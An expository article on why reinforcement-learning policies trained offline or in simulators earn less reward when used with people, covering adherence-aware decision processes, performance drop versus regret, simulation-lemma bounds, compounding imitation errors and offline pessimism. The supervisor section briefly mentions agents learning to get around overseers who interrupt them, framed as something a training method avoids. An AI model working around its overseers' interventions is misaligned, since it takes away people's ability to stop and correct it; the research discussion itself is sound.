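# Why policies trained offline do worse when used with people: randomness in the software, human behaviour and interactive testing

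## What it means to train a policy without people and then use it with them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Engineers often train a policy on records of past decisions or in a simulator, with nobody interacting with it, and then use it with people. A doctor may read its treatment advice, or an operator may watch it drive a robot and take over when something looks wrong. Policies often earn less reward in use than they did in training. Some of the loss comes from people doing things that the training left out, and some from software and machinery that are slower or more random than their simulated versions. Identifying these causes does not show how much of the loss a better policy could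 have avoided.

### A small decision problem

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give an example about machine maintenance. The machine has ten states. States 1 to 8 describe its condition, with 8 meaning broken, and the other two are a normal repair and a long repair. The two possible actions in each period are to wait and to repair. The chance of moving to each next state, called a transition probability, depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The reward for each period is 20 while the machine runs, 18 during a normal repair, 10 during a long repair and 0 when the machine is broken.

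The return of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in period $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet set to 0.99. A reward 100 periods away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a machine that ran forever without trouble would return 20/(1 − 0.99) = 2,000. The policy with the highest return waits in states 1 to 4 and calls for a repair from state 5 onwards.

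This model has no technician, so a repair happens whenever the policy chooses "repair". If the policy is a decision aid, which recommends actions to a person who decides what is done, then choosing "repair" means only that a technician reads the word on a screen. Whoever built the model left out the technician when choosing its states, actions and rewards. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, stresses that people make these choices for an MDP before any learning starts.

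### Training from records and training in a simulator

Offline training means all learning that ends before use. It takes two forms, and they go wrong in different ways.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the term narrowly, to mean learning from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment until training is over. Each entry in the dataset holds a state, the action some earlier decision-maker took, the reward and the next state. For the machine, the dataset would be the plant's maintenance log, which shows what followed the actions technicians took but not what would have followed the actions they passed over. To beat the technicians, a policy has to act differently from them, so it will meet a different mix of states from the one in the log, as Jeen (2025) points out in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. An offline learner cannot test a mistaken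 guess and see it fail, as an agent that learns by acting can, and its typical error is to overrate actions that the data do not contain. Many methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or mark down the value of unrecorded actions.

A simulator removes that restriction because it can compute a next state and a reward for any action, as many times as needed. But Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can score very well by exploiting modelling errors and odd corner cases that exist only in the simulator. Engineers can also combine the two forms by fitting a simulator to logged data. Jeen warns that such simulators are only ever approximately correct and can be wildly wrong outside the data. Taylor considers it an open question when to learn from records, in a simulator or in the real world.

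"Without people" also means something different in each case. Every action in a maintenance log was a technician's decision, made without the aid. The log can therefore show how technicians behave on their own, but not how often they would follow a recommendation. A simulator includes human behaviour only if someone programs it.

After training, the developers freeze the policy, so its parameters stop changing. A frozen policy still responds to each new state, and it can adapt to the person it works with if its input includes the history of the episode. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows for this in its definition of the problem. For instance, a maintenance policy that sees the technician's last ten responses could call for repairs earlier when the technician tends to ignore it, but only if some technicians also ignored it during training.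 Other systems keep learning from their users. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the researchers pretrained a copilot with no pilot present and then fine-tuned it on data from the human pilot.

### What people do to the transition probabilities

A person may be a policy's client, who receives advice and can reject it, a partner who acts in the same environment at the same time, or a supervisor who overrides it. In all of these cases, the physics of the environment can stay exactly as it was in training, but the probability of each next state given the policy's output changes. The policy's choices can affect what happens only through these probabilities.

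**The client.** Suppose she follows a recommendation with probability $\theta$, the adherence level, and otherwise does what she would have done unaided, which is described by a policy $\pi_H$. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that recommending action $a$ in state $s$ then leads to state $s'$ with probability

$$P_{\text{use}}(s' \mid s,a) = \theta\, P(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_{a'} \pi_H(a' \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a')$$

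where $P$ is the transition probability from training. The expected rewards mix in the same way. So the recommendations belong to a new MDP, with its own best policy.

A two-week version of the maintenance problem, with invented numbers, shows how the best policy can change when a person carries it out. A worn part costs 30 to replace this week, because the new one must come by express delivery, or 20 next week. If nobody replaces it by then, the machine breaks, at a cost of 100. In a simulator where recommendations always take effect, the best policy is to wait and replace the part next week, for a return of −20. If the advice instead goes to a technician who replaces the part only half the times the aid recommends it, and never otherwise, the expected return of the same policy is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × (−100) = −60. A policy that recommends replacement this week, and again next week if the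 old part is still there, has an expected return of 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × (−60) = −45. The early recommendation would only waste money in the simulator, but it is worthwhile with this technician because it leaves time for a second recommendation if the first is not followed.

**The partner.** Here the next state depends on two actions, the policy's $a$ and the person's $a_H$. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, and for some of them they placed a human model (a program that stands in for a person) inside the environment and treated its choices as part of the dynamics. In symbols:

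$$P_{\text{use}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,a_H)$$

where $T$ is the game's own transition function. An agent trained by self-play, with copies of itself as partners, learns under the same formula but with its own policy in the place of $\pi_H$. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small game in which both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because a partner who plays well would then bring them both 8. The human picks the wrong branch and they get 1, the worst result in the game. In a competitive game the same kind of slip works in the agent's favour: an agent that expected 3 gets 7. This is their explanation of why agents that never met a person in training could still beat human experts at Go, and it is a reason not to take such victories as evidence about cooperation.

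**The supervisor.** Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the MDP so that the executed action may differ from the one the policy selected. If the supervisor's reaction depends only on the state and the proposed action, the client's formula applies again, with $\theta$ replaced by the chance that she lets that action through. *TRANSIC* (2024) describes a typical arrangement, in which an operator watches a simulator-trained robot and decides at every time step whether to intervene. Suppose a warehouse robot's quickest route runs close to people, and a supervisor stops it there on most trips, so that a longer route now gets it to the shelf sooner. A policy trained in a simulator without a supervisor will still take the short route.

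Adding the supervisor to the training does not guarantee that the policy will take her into account. Langlois and Everitt prove that whether it does depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, credits results to the action that was executed. It converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, even when people intervened throughout training. Langlois and Everitt see this as an advantage where developers do not want an agent to learn to get around its overseers.

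All these formulas treat the person's habits as fixed, which is a favourable assumption. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts engaged less and less with AI advice when it came continuously, so $\theta$ can drift. People also do not always fall back on the choice they would have made unaided. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), advice shifted related treatment choices, an effect beyond acceptance or rejection of the advice. People also learn as they work with a policy. *i-Sim2Real* (2022), on a robot that plays table tennis with people, lists as a limitation that some of the measured improvement may be the human's and not the policy's. Adding trust or skill to the state can restore the MDP, but the policy will rarely be able to observe them.

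### Performance drop and regret

Two quantities describe how badly a move from training to use has gone. The performance drop compares one policy across two settings:

$$\text{drop} = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{use}}(\pi)$$

Regret compares policies within the setting of use:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{use}}(\pi') - J_{\text{use}}(\pi)$$

Suppose a policy returns 100 in the simulator and 60 with people, and the best possible policy would return 65 with those same people. The drop is 40 and the regret is 5. Perfect retraining would recover 5 of the 40 lost points, and no policy could recover the other 35 with these people in this environment.

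The two-week maintenance problem has the same drop, from −20 to −60. Its regret is 15, since the best advice for that technician returns −45. Someone who knew only the drops could not tell the two cases apart, and other numbers could easily give a drop of 40 with zero regret. A drop shows that use is harder than training, that the policy is wrong for use, or some of both, so it does not by itself show that the policy is suboptimal.

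Conversely, a small drop does not mean that a policy is good. A policy that acts at random will probably score about as badly in use as in training, as the survey of zero-shot generalisation notes, so its drop is near zero even though its regret may be very large. The drop can even be negative when people catch the policy's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues define the "performance gap" as the absolute difference between the two returns, which hides whether the policy did better or worse in use. They state the goal of transfer as making this gap small, but a robot that never moves could meet that goal as written. A better approach, which the survey recommends, is to look at the return in use first and treat the gap as a supplement.

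The literature uses "sim-to-real gap" for both drop and regret. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) uses it for the difference between a policy's scores in the simulator and in reality, which is a drop. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) use it for how far a policy falls short of the best policy in the real world, which is regret. A policy can have a small gap in one sense and a large gap in the other.

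Regret is more useful but much harder to measure, because nobody knows the best possible policy for a given group of people. Carroll and colleagues approximated it in simulation by training a "gold standard" agent with the same human model they later used as the test partner. This agent scored lower than self-play agents do with their own copies, which they attributed to the human model's weaker play, so part of the self-play agents' drop was unavoidable. But the self-play agents also scored significantly lower than the gold standard when paired with the same model, and that gap is regret. With real people, researchers can usually establish only a lower bound on regret. If another policy does better with the same people, the first policy's regret is at least the difference between them. Failing to find a better policy is only weak evidence that the first is optimal.

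### Where the losses come from

One source of the drop in performance is how the software and machinery behave. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators typically leave out random disturbances or reduce them to simple noise. The 2025 survey of sim-to-real methods adds that in most simulators actions take effect instantly, while real mechanisms have delays. Human behaviour is another source. The simulated player in *i-Sim2Real* was little more than a range of ball positions and speeds, drawn independently for each ball, with no spin, stamina or intention. Both sources lead to a third, which is unfamiliar states. A late action or a rejected recommendation puts the system in a state where the policy had little or no training, and its errors there can build on one another. Theoretical error bounds are meant to limit this build-up.

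Different kinds of study address different parts of this problem. Theory can bound the loss under stated assumptions, but it seldom shows how large the loss is in practice. Researchers can estimate regret fairly directly only in simulation, where they can add delay or a disobedient user one at a time and then train a new policy for the changed conditions. Laboratory experiments involve real people, but usually in short sessions and on artificial tasks. Past records show what people did with the advice they received, but not what they would have done with other advice. Researchers can measure the return that matters in live use, but there the software, the people and the states they encounter all differ from training at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a loss.

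## What theory says when the states met in use differ from those in training

The mix of states a policy visits, the decision problem's transition probabilities and its reward can all differ between training and use. A different mix of states doesn't change the best policy, but a change in either of the other two can.

Suppose technicians start to consult the maintenance aid only about machines that already sound bad. The machines wear as before and the technicians respond to the advice as before, but most of the machines they ask about are now heavily worn. A policy that chose the best action in every state would still be optimal. A learned policy is only approximately right, and its mistakes in states that were rare in training now have a larger effect on its average performance. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes while the right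 answer to each input stays the same.

If the technicians begin to ignore half of the recommendations, the transition probabilities change. The reward changes if every alert interrupts an operator who has other work and the training reward did not penalize interruptions. The policy will then send too many alerts even if the machine and the operator behave exactly as the simulator predicted. These shifts often occur together. For example, when technicians put off repairs, some machines become more worn than any in the simulator.

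### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value can move when transitions and rewards differ from those in training. It goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version with exact constants for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference in expected reward between training and use. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest difference in the next-state probabilities, measured in the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute differences over all next states. Then for any policy and any starting state

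$$|V_{\text{train}} - V_{\text{use}}| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the policy's expected return from that state. Moving 1% of the probability from one next state to another subtracts 0.01 in one place and adds 0.01 in another, so it gives $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. Half of $\epsilon_T$ is therefore the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place.

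The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Reward errors are multiplied by it once, because the reward can be wrong at each step. Transition errors are multiplied by its square, because a transition can be wrong at any of those steps, and each wrong transition can affect up to that many later steps.

Lobel and Parr show that this classic bound is far too large when the horizon is long. It lets the model misplace the same share of probability at every step without end, until the total exceeds 100%. A system that is already off course cannot leave the course again. Keeping track of the probability that is still in the right place gives them a smaller bound. With $\delta = \epsilon_T/2$ for the misplaced share, it comes to

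$$|V_{\text{train}} - V_{\text{use}}| \le \frac{\gamma\delta + (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}$$

No smaller bound is possible under these assumptions, because they construct a case that reaches it. In training, a state pays 1 at every step forever. In use, each step carries a small chance of falling into a second state that pays nothing and has no exit. With correct rewards and 1% of the probability in the wrong place, the two formulas give:

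| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Largest possible return | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The same 1% error can reduce the return by about 8% over a short horizon and by 91% over a long one. People can easily cause larger errors. A technician who rejects one recommendation in ten could misplace up to 10% of the probability at every step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the tight bound on the loss is then 91 out of a possible 100, so it rules out only the very largest losses.

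The lemma compares one policy in two settings, so it bounds the performance drop. Lobel and Parr also show that regret is at most twice the same bound. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy in use and $\hat\pi$ for the best policy in training. The regret of $\hat\pi$ splits into three differences:

$$[J_{\text{use}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{train}}(\pi^*)] + [J_{\text{train}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{train}}(\hat\pi)] + [J_{\text{train}}(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{use}}(\hat\pi)]$$

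The middle difference cannot be positive because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in training. The lemma bounds the other two. In the two-week example of the worn part, $\pi^*$ recommends replacing it at once and $\hat\pi$ waits a week. The three differences are −15, −10 and 40, which add up to the regret of 15. The drop of 40 overstated the regret because recommending replacement at once also does worse with a reluctant technician than in the simulator.

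The bound holds only if the model is nearly right in every state and for every policy. Simulators fitted to logged decisions are accurate mainly where the log has data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma for these simulators, with an extra term that grows as the new policy differs more from the policy that produced the log.

How pessimistic is the bound? Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, writes the lemma as an exact equation:

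$$Q^\pi - \hat Q^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P - \hat P)V^\pi$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the value of taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards, $P$ holds the true transition probabilities, and hats mark the model's versions. The error in the probabilities is multiplied by $V^\pi$, the value of the states they lead to, so confusing two next states of equal value adds no error. Suppose the model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, but the predicted and actual next states never differ in value by more than 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the total error is then at most 0.99, against 49.7 in the worst case. A rejected recommendation therefore does little harm if the technician's own choice leaves the machine in about as good a state, and a great deal if it leads to a breakdown that nobody can repair.

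*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result to argue that better analysis of the gap will not help much more, and that gains must come from the objective used to train the simulator.

### How errors compound

Policies also make mistakes, and one mistake can lead to a state where another is more likely. The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps.

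Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on average over the states the expert visits. The policy follows the expert's path until its first error, so the probability that it errs at all during the task is at most $T\epsilon$. After that error, it may be in states the expert never visited, where it may err more often than it did in training. At worst, it incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Its expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$.

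With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, the bound is 25. If each error costs 1 and the policy is immediately back on course, still with a 1% error rate, the expected cost is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the policy never recovers from its first error and pays 1 from then on, the cost at step $t$ is the probability that an error has already happened:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 10.9$$

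That is about 22 times as much for a policy with the same score on its training data. Over 100 steps the two costs become 1 and 37.2, so doubling the task doubles one and more than triples the other. (Lobel and Parr's tight bound for 50 steps gives 10.5 with the same 1%. It is slightly lower because a wrong transition cannot affect the first reward.)

How fast a policy's extra cost can grow with the number of steps, $T$, depends on how easily the expert can repair an error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the policy's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. When errors are easy to repair, $u$ is a small constant, but otherwise it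 can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound $T^2\epsilon$.

A person can also cause the first departure, by declining a repair or grabbing the wheel, and may do so far more often than once in a hundred steps. Sometimes a policy's own past actions keep it off course. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car trained on human driving whose inputs include its previous action. Human drivers who are braking usually continue to brake, so the rule "brake if you were just braking" predicts the recorded data very well. A car that has learned this rule keeps braking after it brakes once by mistake.

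### When practice is milder, and when it is worse

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. If the policy can represent the expert exactly, enough data removes the error, and plain cloning works. If it cannot, but the expert visits each state the learner reaches at least $1/C$ times as often as the learner does, the extra cost is at most $TCu\epsilon$, which grows linearly with the length of the task. The quadratic cost is unavoidable without further help from the expert only when the expert never visits some of those states. Spencer and colleagues suspect the middle regime is common in real applications. They found that the standard benchmarks of the time belonged to the easiest regime, so good scores on those benchmarks are poor evidence that compounding errors are harmless.

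In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how much data cloning needs, whereas the older bound takes the error rate as given. If the policy trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises low probabilities for the expert's actions, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically. When the total reward has a fixed range, the number need not grow at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the regret. The result assumes that the policy class contains the expert and uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert is deterministic, always acting the same way in the same state. For experts who vary, the paper proves that quadratic growth can be unavoidable, though a condition similar to recoverability removes it. Human experts do vary,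 so the slower growth does not automatically apply to their records.

The error in use can be much worse in physical control, where a learner can approximate actions such as steering angles and forces but never match them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this error can grow exponentially with the horizon, relative to the error on the expert's data. The result holds for any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from expert data, whether by cloning or offline reinforcement learning, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. This is because the demonstrations can fit two different systems, and a controller that copies the expert well in one makes the other unstable. In the paper's simulation of such a case, every learned policy eventually did worse than doing nothing.

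The exponential result is also a worst case, and there are ways to avoid it. Simchowitz and colleagues show that cloning works if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. Policies that commit to several actions at a time also did better in their simulation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Committing to a sequence has a drawback around people, because a robot that executes eight actions between observations is slower to detect that someone has moved. More varied data do not have this drawback. A log from technicians who sometimes delay repairs, or make mistakes and correct them, covers states that a log of perfect maintenance would lack.

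### DAgger and what it asks of people

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting expert answers in the states the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then acts, and the expert names the right action for each state it visits. The algorithm adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set and repeats. Under the assumptions of the proof, some policy in the sequence has an extra cost of about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error that the best available policy makes on the collected states. *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that this guarantee depends on achieving a low error on those states and does not ensure good performance from limited data.

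In a racing game where a human expert supplied the steering, cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all alike and never included a recovery from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Each round was one lap of about 1,000 images, so the expert supplied about 15,000 steering values. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The expert there was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so the experiment did not test how well a person could label the data.

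A person who labels for DAgger has to give the correct action while the learned policy is in control. Spencer and colleagues call this cognitively challenging, because the expert must supply quick control signals without feeling their effect, and they consider it impractical in many settings. Later variants reduce the work. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help only in new or risky states, and HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to take over. The method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) waits until the learner finishes an episode and then requests labels only for states unlike those already in the data, so nobody has to answer in real time.

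Whether interactive labels are worth collecting depends on whether one counts labelled episodes or single states. Foster and colleagues found that interaction cannot, in general, beat cloning per labelled episode. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted states. They proved that asking the expert about one state at a time needs fewer labels than cloning if the expert can easily recover from errors. The advantage disappears if an interactive label costs too much more than a recorded one. On several simulated robot tasks, their method matched or beat cloning with half the labels, though the experts were trained networks rather than people.

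Training a decision aid with DAgger requires an expert to label the states and users to produce them. If engineers run DAgger in a simulator where every recommendation takes effect, the expert will never see a machine left unrepaired because a user rejected the recommendation.

### Actions that the data do not contain

Offline reinforcement learning tends to overrate unrecorded actions because of how it estimates their value. Q-learning takes the value of an action to be the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

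$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum favours the actions whose values are most overestimated. Suppose ten actions are each worth 50, and each estimate is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. The highest estimate is then 60 unless all ten are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The update passes this overestimate back to earlier states, where another maximum can add to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that with a fixed dataset, an action outside the data can keep a high value it was randomly given at the start of training, because nothing corrects it.

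The usual response is pessimism, lowering each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain it with a single choice among actions. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 0.70, give or take 0.04, and a rarely tried one has 0.90, give or take 0.50. A learner that trusts the estimates takes the second, while a pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the intervals, 0.66 and 0.40, and takes the first. If the intervals are valid, the pessimistic learner loses at most the amount by which the lower end understates the best action's value. By the same reasoning, a learner that trusts its estimates needs data that cover every policy it might consider, whereas a pessimistic one can do nearly as well as any single policy that the data cover well.

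Conservative Q-learning builds the pessimism into training. Zhang, Shao and colleagues, in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as

$$\min_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a) - \mathcal{T}Q(s,a))^2\right]$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\mathcal{T}Q$ is the target on the right-hand side of the Q-learning update. The first term pushes down the values of actions the current policy would choose, and the second pushes up the values of recorded actions. They cancel where the policy does what the data do, so the pressure falls on actions that the policy likes and the data lack. The last term keeps the values consistent with the recorded rewards and transitions.

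Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never evaluates an unrecorded action. It estimates the value of a state by averaging over the actions recorded there, with more weight on those with higher values. It then trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those whose value is above this estimate.

Both methods have drawbacks. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions even when their true value is high. According to *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a policy that must stay close to records from several people can settle on an ineffective average of their conflicting actions. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages their actions drives into it. So varied records,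 which help a policy recover from errors, can hurt a method that ties the policy too simply to the data.

A policy that is cautious about its actions can still end up in unfamiliar states. Zhang and colleagues point out that one standard dataset for a simulated running robot has up to a million entries but only about 1,000 starting states, each described by 17 numbers. A test run will probably start in a new state and can then drift further from the data. They train the policy to steer back towards states in the data.

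None of this provides data on how people react to advice. Jiang and Xie recommend offline learning for medicine and education because patients and students are part of the environment and hard to simulate. A log of real decisions does contain their behaviour, but not their responses to an aid that did not yet exist. A pessimistic method computes its penalty from how often an action appears in the log, where "repair" means a repair that a technician carried out. If the log contains thousands of repairs, the penalty on recommending one is close to zero, although nobody has recorded what technicians do when a screen tells them to repair.

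More data of the same kind cannot fix this. In the example of the worn part, the log of unaided work is the same whether technicians would follow every recommendation or only half of them. Any offline method therefore produces the same policy in both cases, even if the engineers have a perfect model of the machine. Advice to wait a week has a regret of 0 if technicians always comply and 15 if they comply half the time. Advice to replace the part at once has a regret of 10 if they always comply and 0 if they comply half the time. Choosing at random, with a 60% chance of advising immediate replacement and a 40% chance of advising a week's wait, gives an expected regret of 6 in either case. No policy can guarantee less until somebody observes how technicians respond.

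## What theory says when people may reject the advice

Once engineers know how often people follow recommendations, and what they do otherwise, they can calculate what a policy will earn in use. With an adherence level of $\theta$ and an unaided policy $\pi_H$, a person behaves according to the effective policy

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}(a \mid s) = \theta\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\theta)\,\pi_H(a \mid s)$$

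where $\pi$ is the advice. It is natural to expect that a mixture of good advice and ordinary practice will earn something between the two. That would be true if each person picked one of the two policies at the start and kept to it. If people can switch at every step, the mixture can do worse than either.

### Two examples of harmful advice

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two decisions. Going left at the start ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right gives a reward of 1 and left gives −1. The best policy goes right twice and earns 1. Without help, an inexperienced user goes left at the start and earns 0.5. If they reached the second choice, they would choose at random.

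An assistant now recommends going right both times. With probability $1-\theta$ the user rejects the first recommendation and collects 0.5. Otherwise they reach the second choice, where they go right with probability $\theta + (1-\theta)/2$ and left with probability $(1-\theta)/2$, which is worth $\theta$ on average. The expected return is therefore

$$\frac{1-\theta}{2} + \theta^2$$

The return is below 0.5 whenever the user accepts less than half of the recommendations. It is lowest, at 0.4375, when the user accepts 25% of them. The advice draws the user away from a safe option to a place where they need a second piece of advice, which they will probably reject. At that acceptance rate, the best advice is to go left, which gives a return of 0.5. The regret is therefore only 0.0625, although the return is 0.5625 lower than in training.

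Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example in which even much higher adherence is not enough. A doctor starts in State 1 and moves to either State 2, which gives a reward of 0.1, or State 3, which gives none. From either one, the next step leads to State 4, which gives a reward of 1 in every period forever, or State 5, which never gives any. The doctor normally goes through State 3 to State 4. State 2 could represent a new treatment that the doctor does not normally prescribe and would handle badly, ending up in State 5. With a discount factor of 0.5, the doctor's total reward is 0.5 without advice and 0.55 under the optimal plan, which goes through State 2 to State 4.

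If the doctor follows this advice with probability $\theta$, the return is $0.5 + \theta(\theta - 0.95)$. A doctor who follows it 90% of the time gets a return of 0.455, which is worse than the 0.5 a doctor gets with no advice.

Some of this loss occurs because the policy recommends going from State 3 to State 5. This makes no difference under full adherence, because the plan never visits State 3, but a doctor who rejects the first recommendation does go there and then receives bad advice. If the aid recommends the best action in every state, the return is $0.5 + 0.5\,\theta(\theta - 0.9)$, which equals the break-even value of 0.5 at 90% adherence and is below it at any lower level except zero.

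| Adherence level | Bad advice in State 3 | Best action in every state | Best advice for this doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 90% | 0.455 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A learned policy could easily have the defect in the second column, since it gets little practice in states that its own plan avoids.

### How large the loss can be

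Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100%, and any amount, there is a problem in which ordinary optimal advice lowers the total reward by more than that amount. The proof uses the same five states and lets the discount factor approach 1. Ending up in State 5 then forfeits a reward of 1 per period over a longer and longer horizon, while the gain from visiting State 2 stays at 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.99 and 90% adherence, the doctor earns 98.0 unaided and 80.5 with the advice, or 89.3 if the aid recommends the best action in every state. At 0.999, the losses relative to the unaided doctor are about 180 and 90, respectively.

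These are absolute amounts. As a share of the doctor's unaided reward, the loss levels off at 18%, or 9% for the better policy. If State 5 were worse, with a reward of −9 per period instead of 0, even the better policy would lose about 90%. So no adherence level short of 100% is safe in every problem, but the proof does not show how often real problems look like this.

In the same model, the mixture can also beat both policies. Suppose State 5 pays 2 per period instead of nothing, so that going there from State 2 or State 3 is now the right choice. The doctor would go there from State 2 but never visits State 2, and the aid would go there from State 3 but never plans to visit State 3. At 50% adherence they earn 0.775 together, against 0.55 for the aid's policy and 0.5 for the doctor's. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that, in their model, the mixture can beat both policies only if neither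 policy is optimal.

### Computing advice for a given adherence level

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call the task of finding the best advice under the effective policy an adherence-aware MDP. The value of a state under the best advice satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\theta\,Q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_{a'}\pi_H(a' \mid s)\,Q(s,a')\right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ if the person carries it out. This is an ordinary MDP with the mixed transition probabilities and rewards described earlier. Standard methods solve it, and the best advice never needs to be random or to depend on the history.

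The second term inside the brackets does not depend on the recommendation, so as long as $\theta$ is above zero, the aid should recommend the action with the highest $Q$, just as it would for a user who always obeyed. Adherence affects the best advice only by changing the value of the next states, where the person may reject further advice. One-off decisions therefore need no adjustment. If patients arrive independently and treating one does not affect the next, rejections lower the return but do not change the best advice.

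The best achievable return never falls as adherence rises, because the aid can still reproduce the old result with more compliant people by sometimes recommending what they would have done anyway. At zero adherence, the return is the same as without the aid, so in this model correctly adjusted advice never does harm. There is also always an adherence level above which the ordinary optimal policy remains the best advice, which is 50% in the two-step example and 90% in the five-state one.

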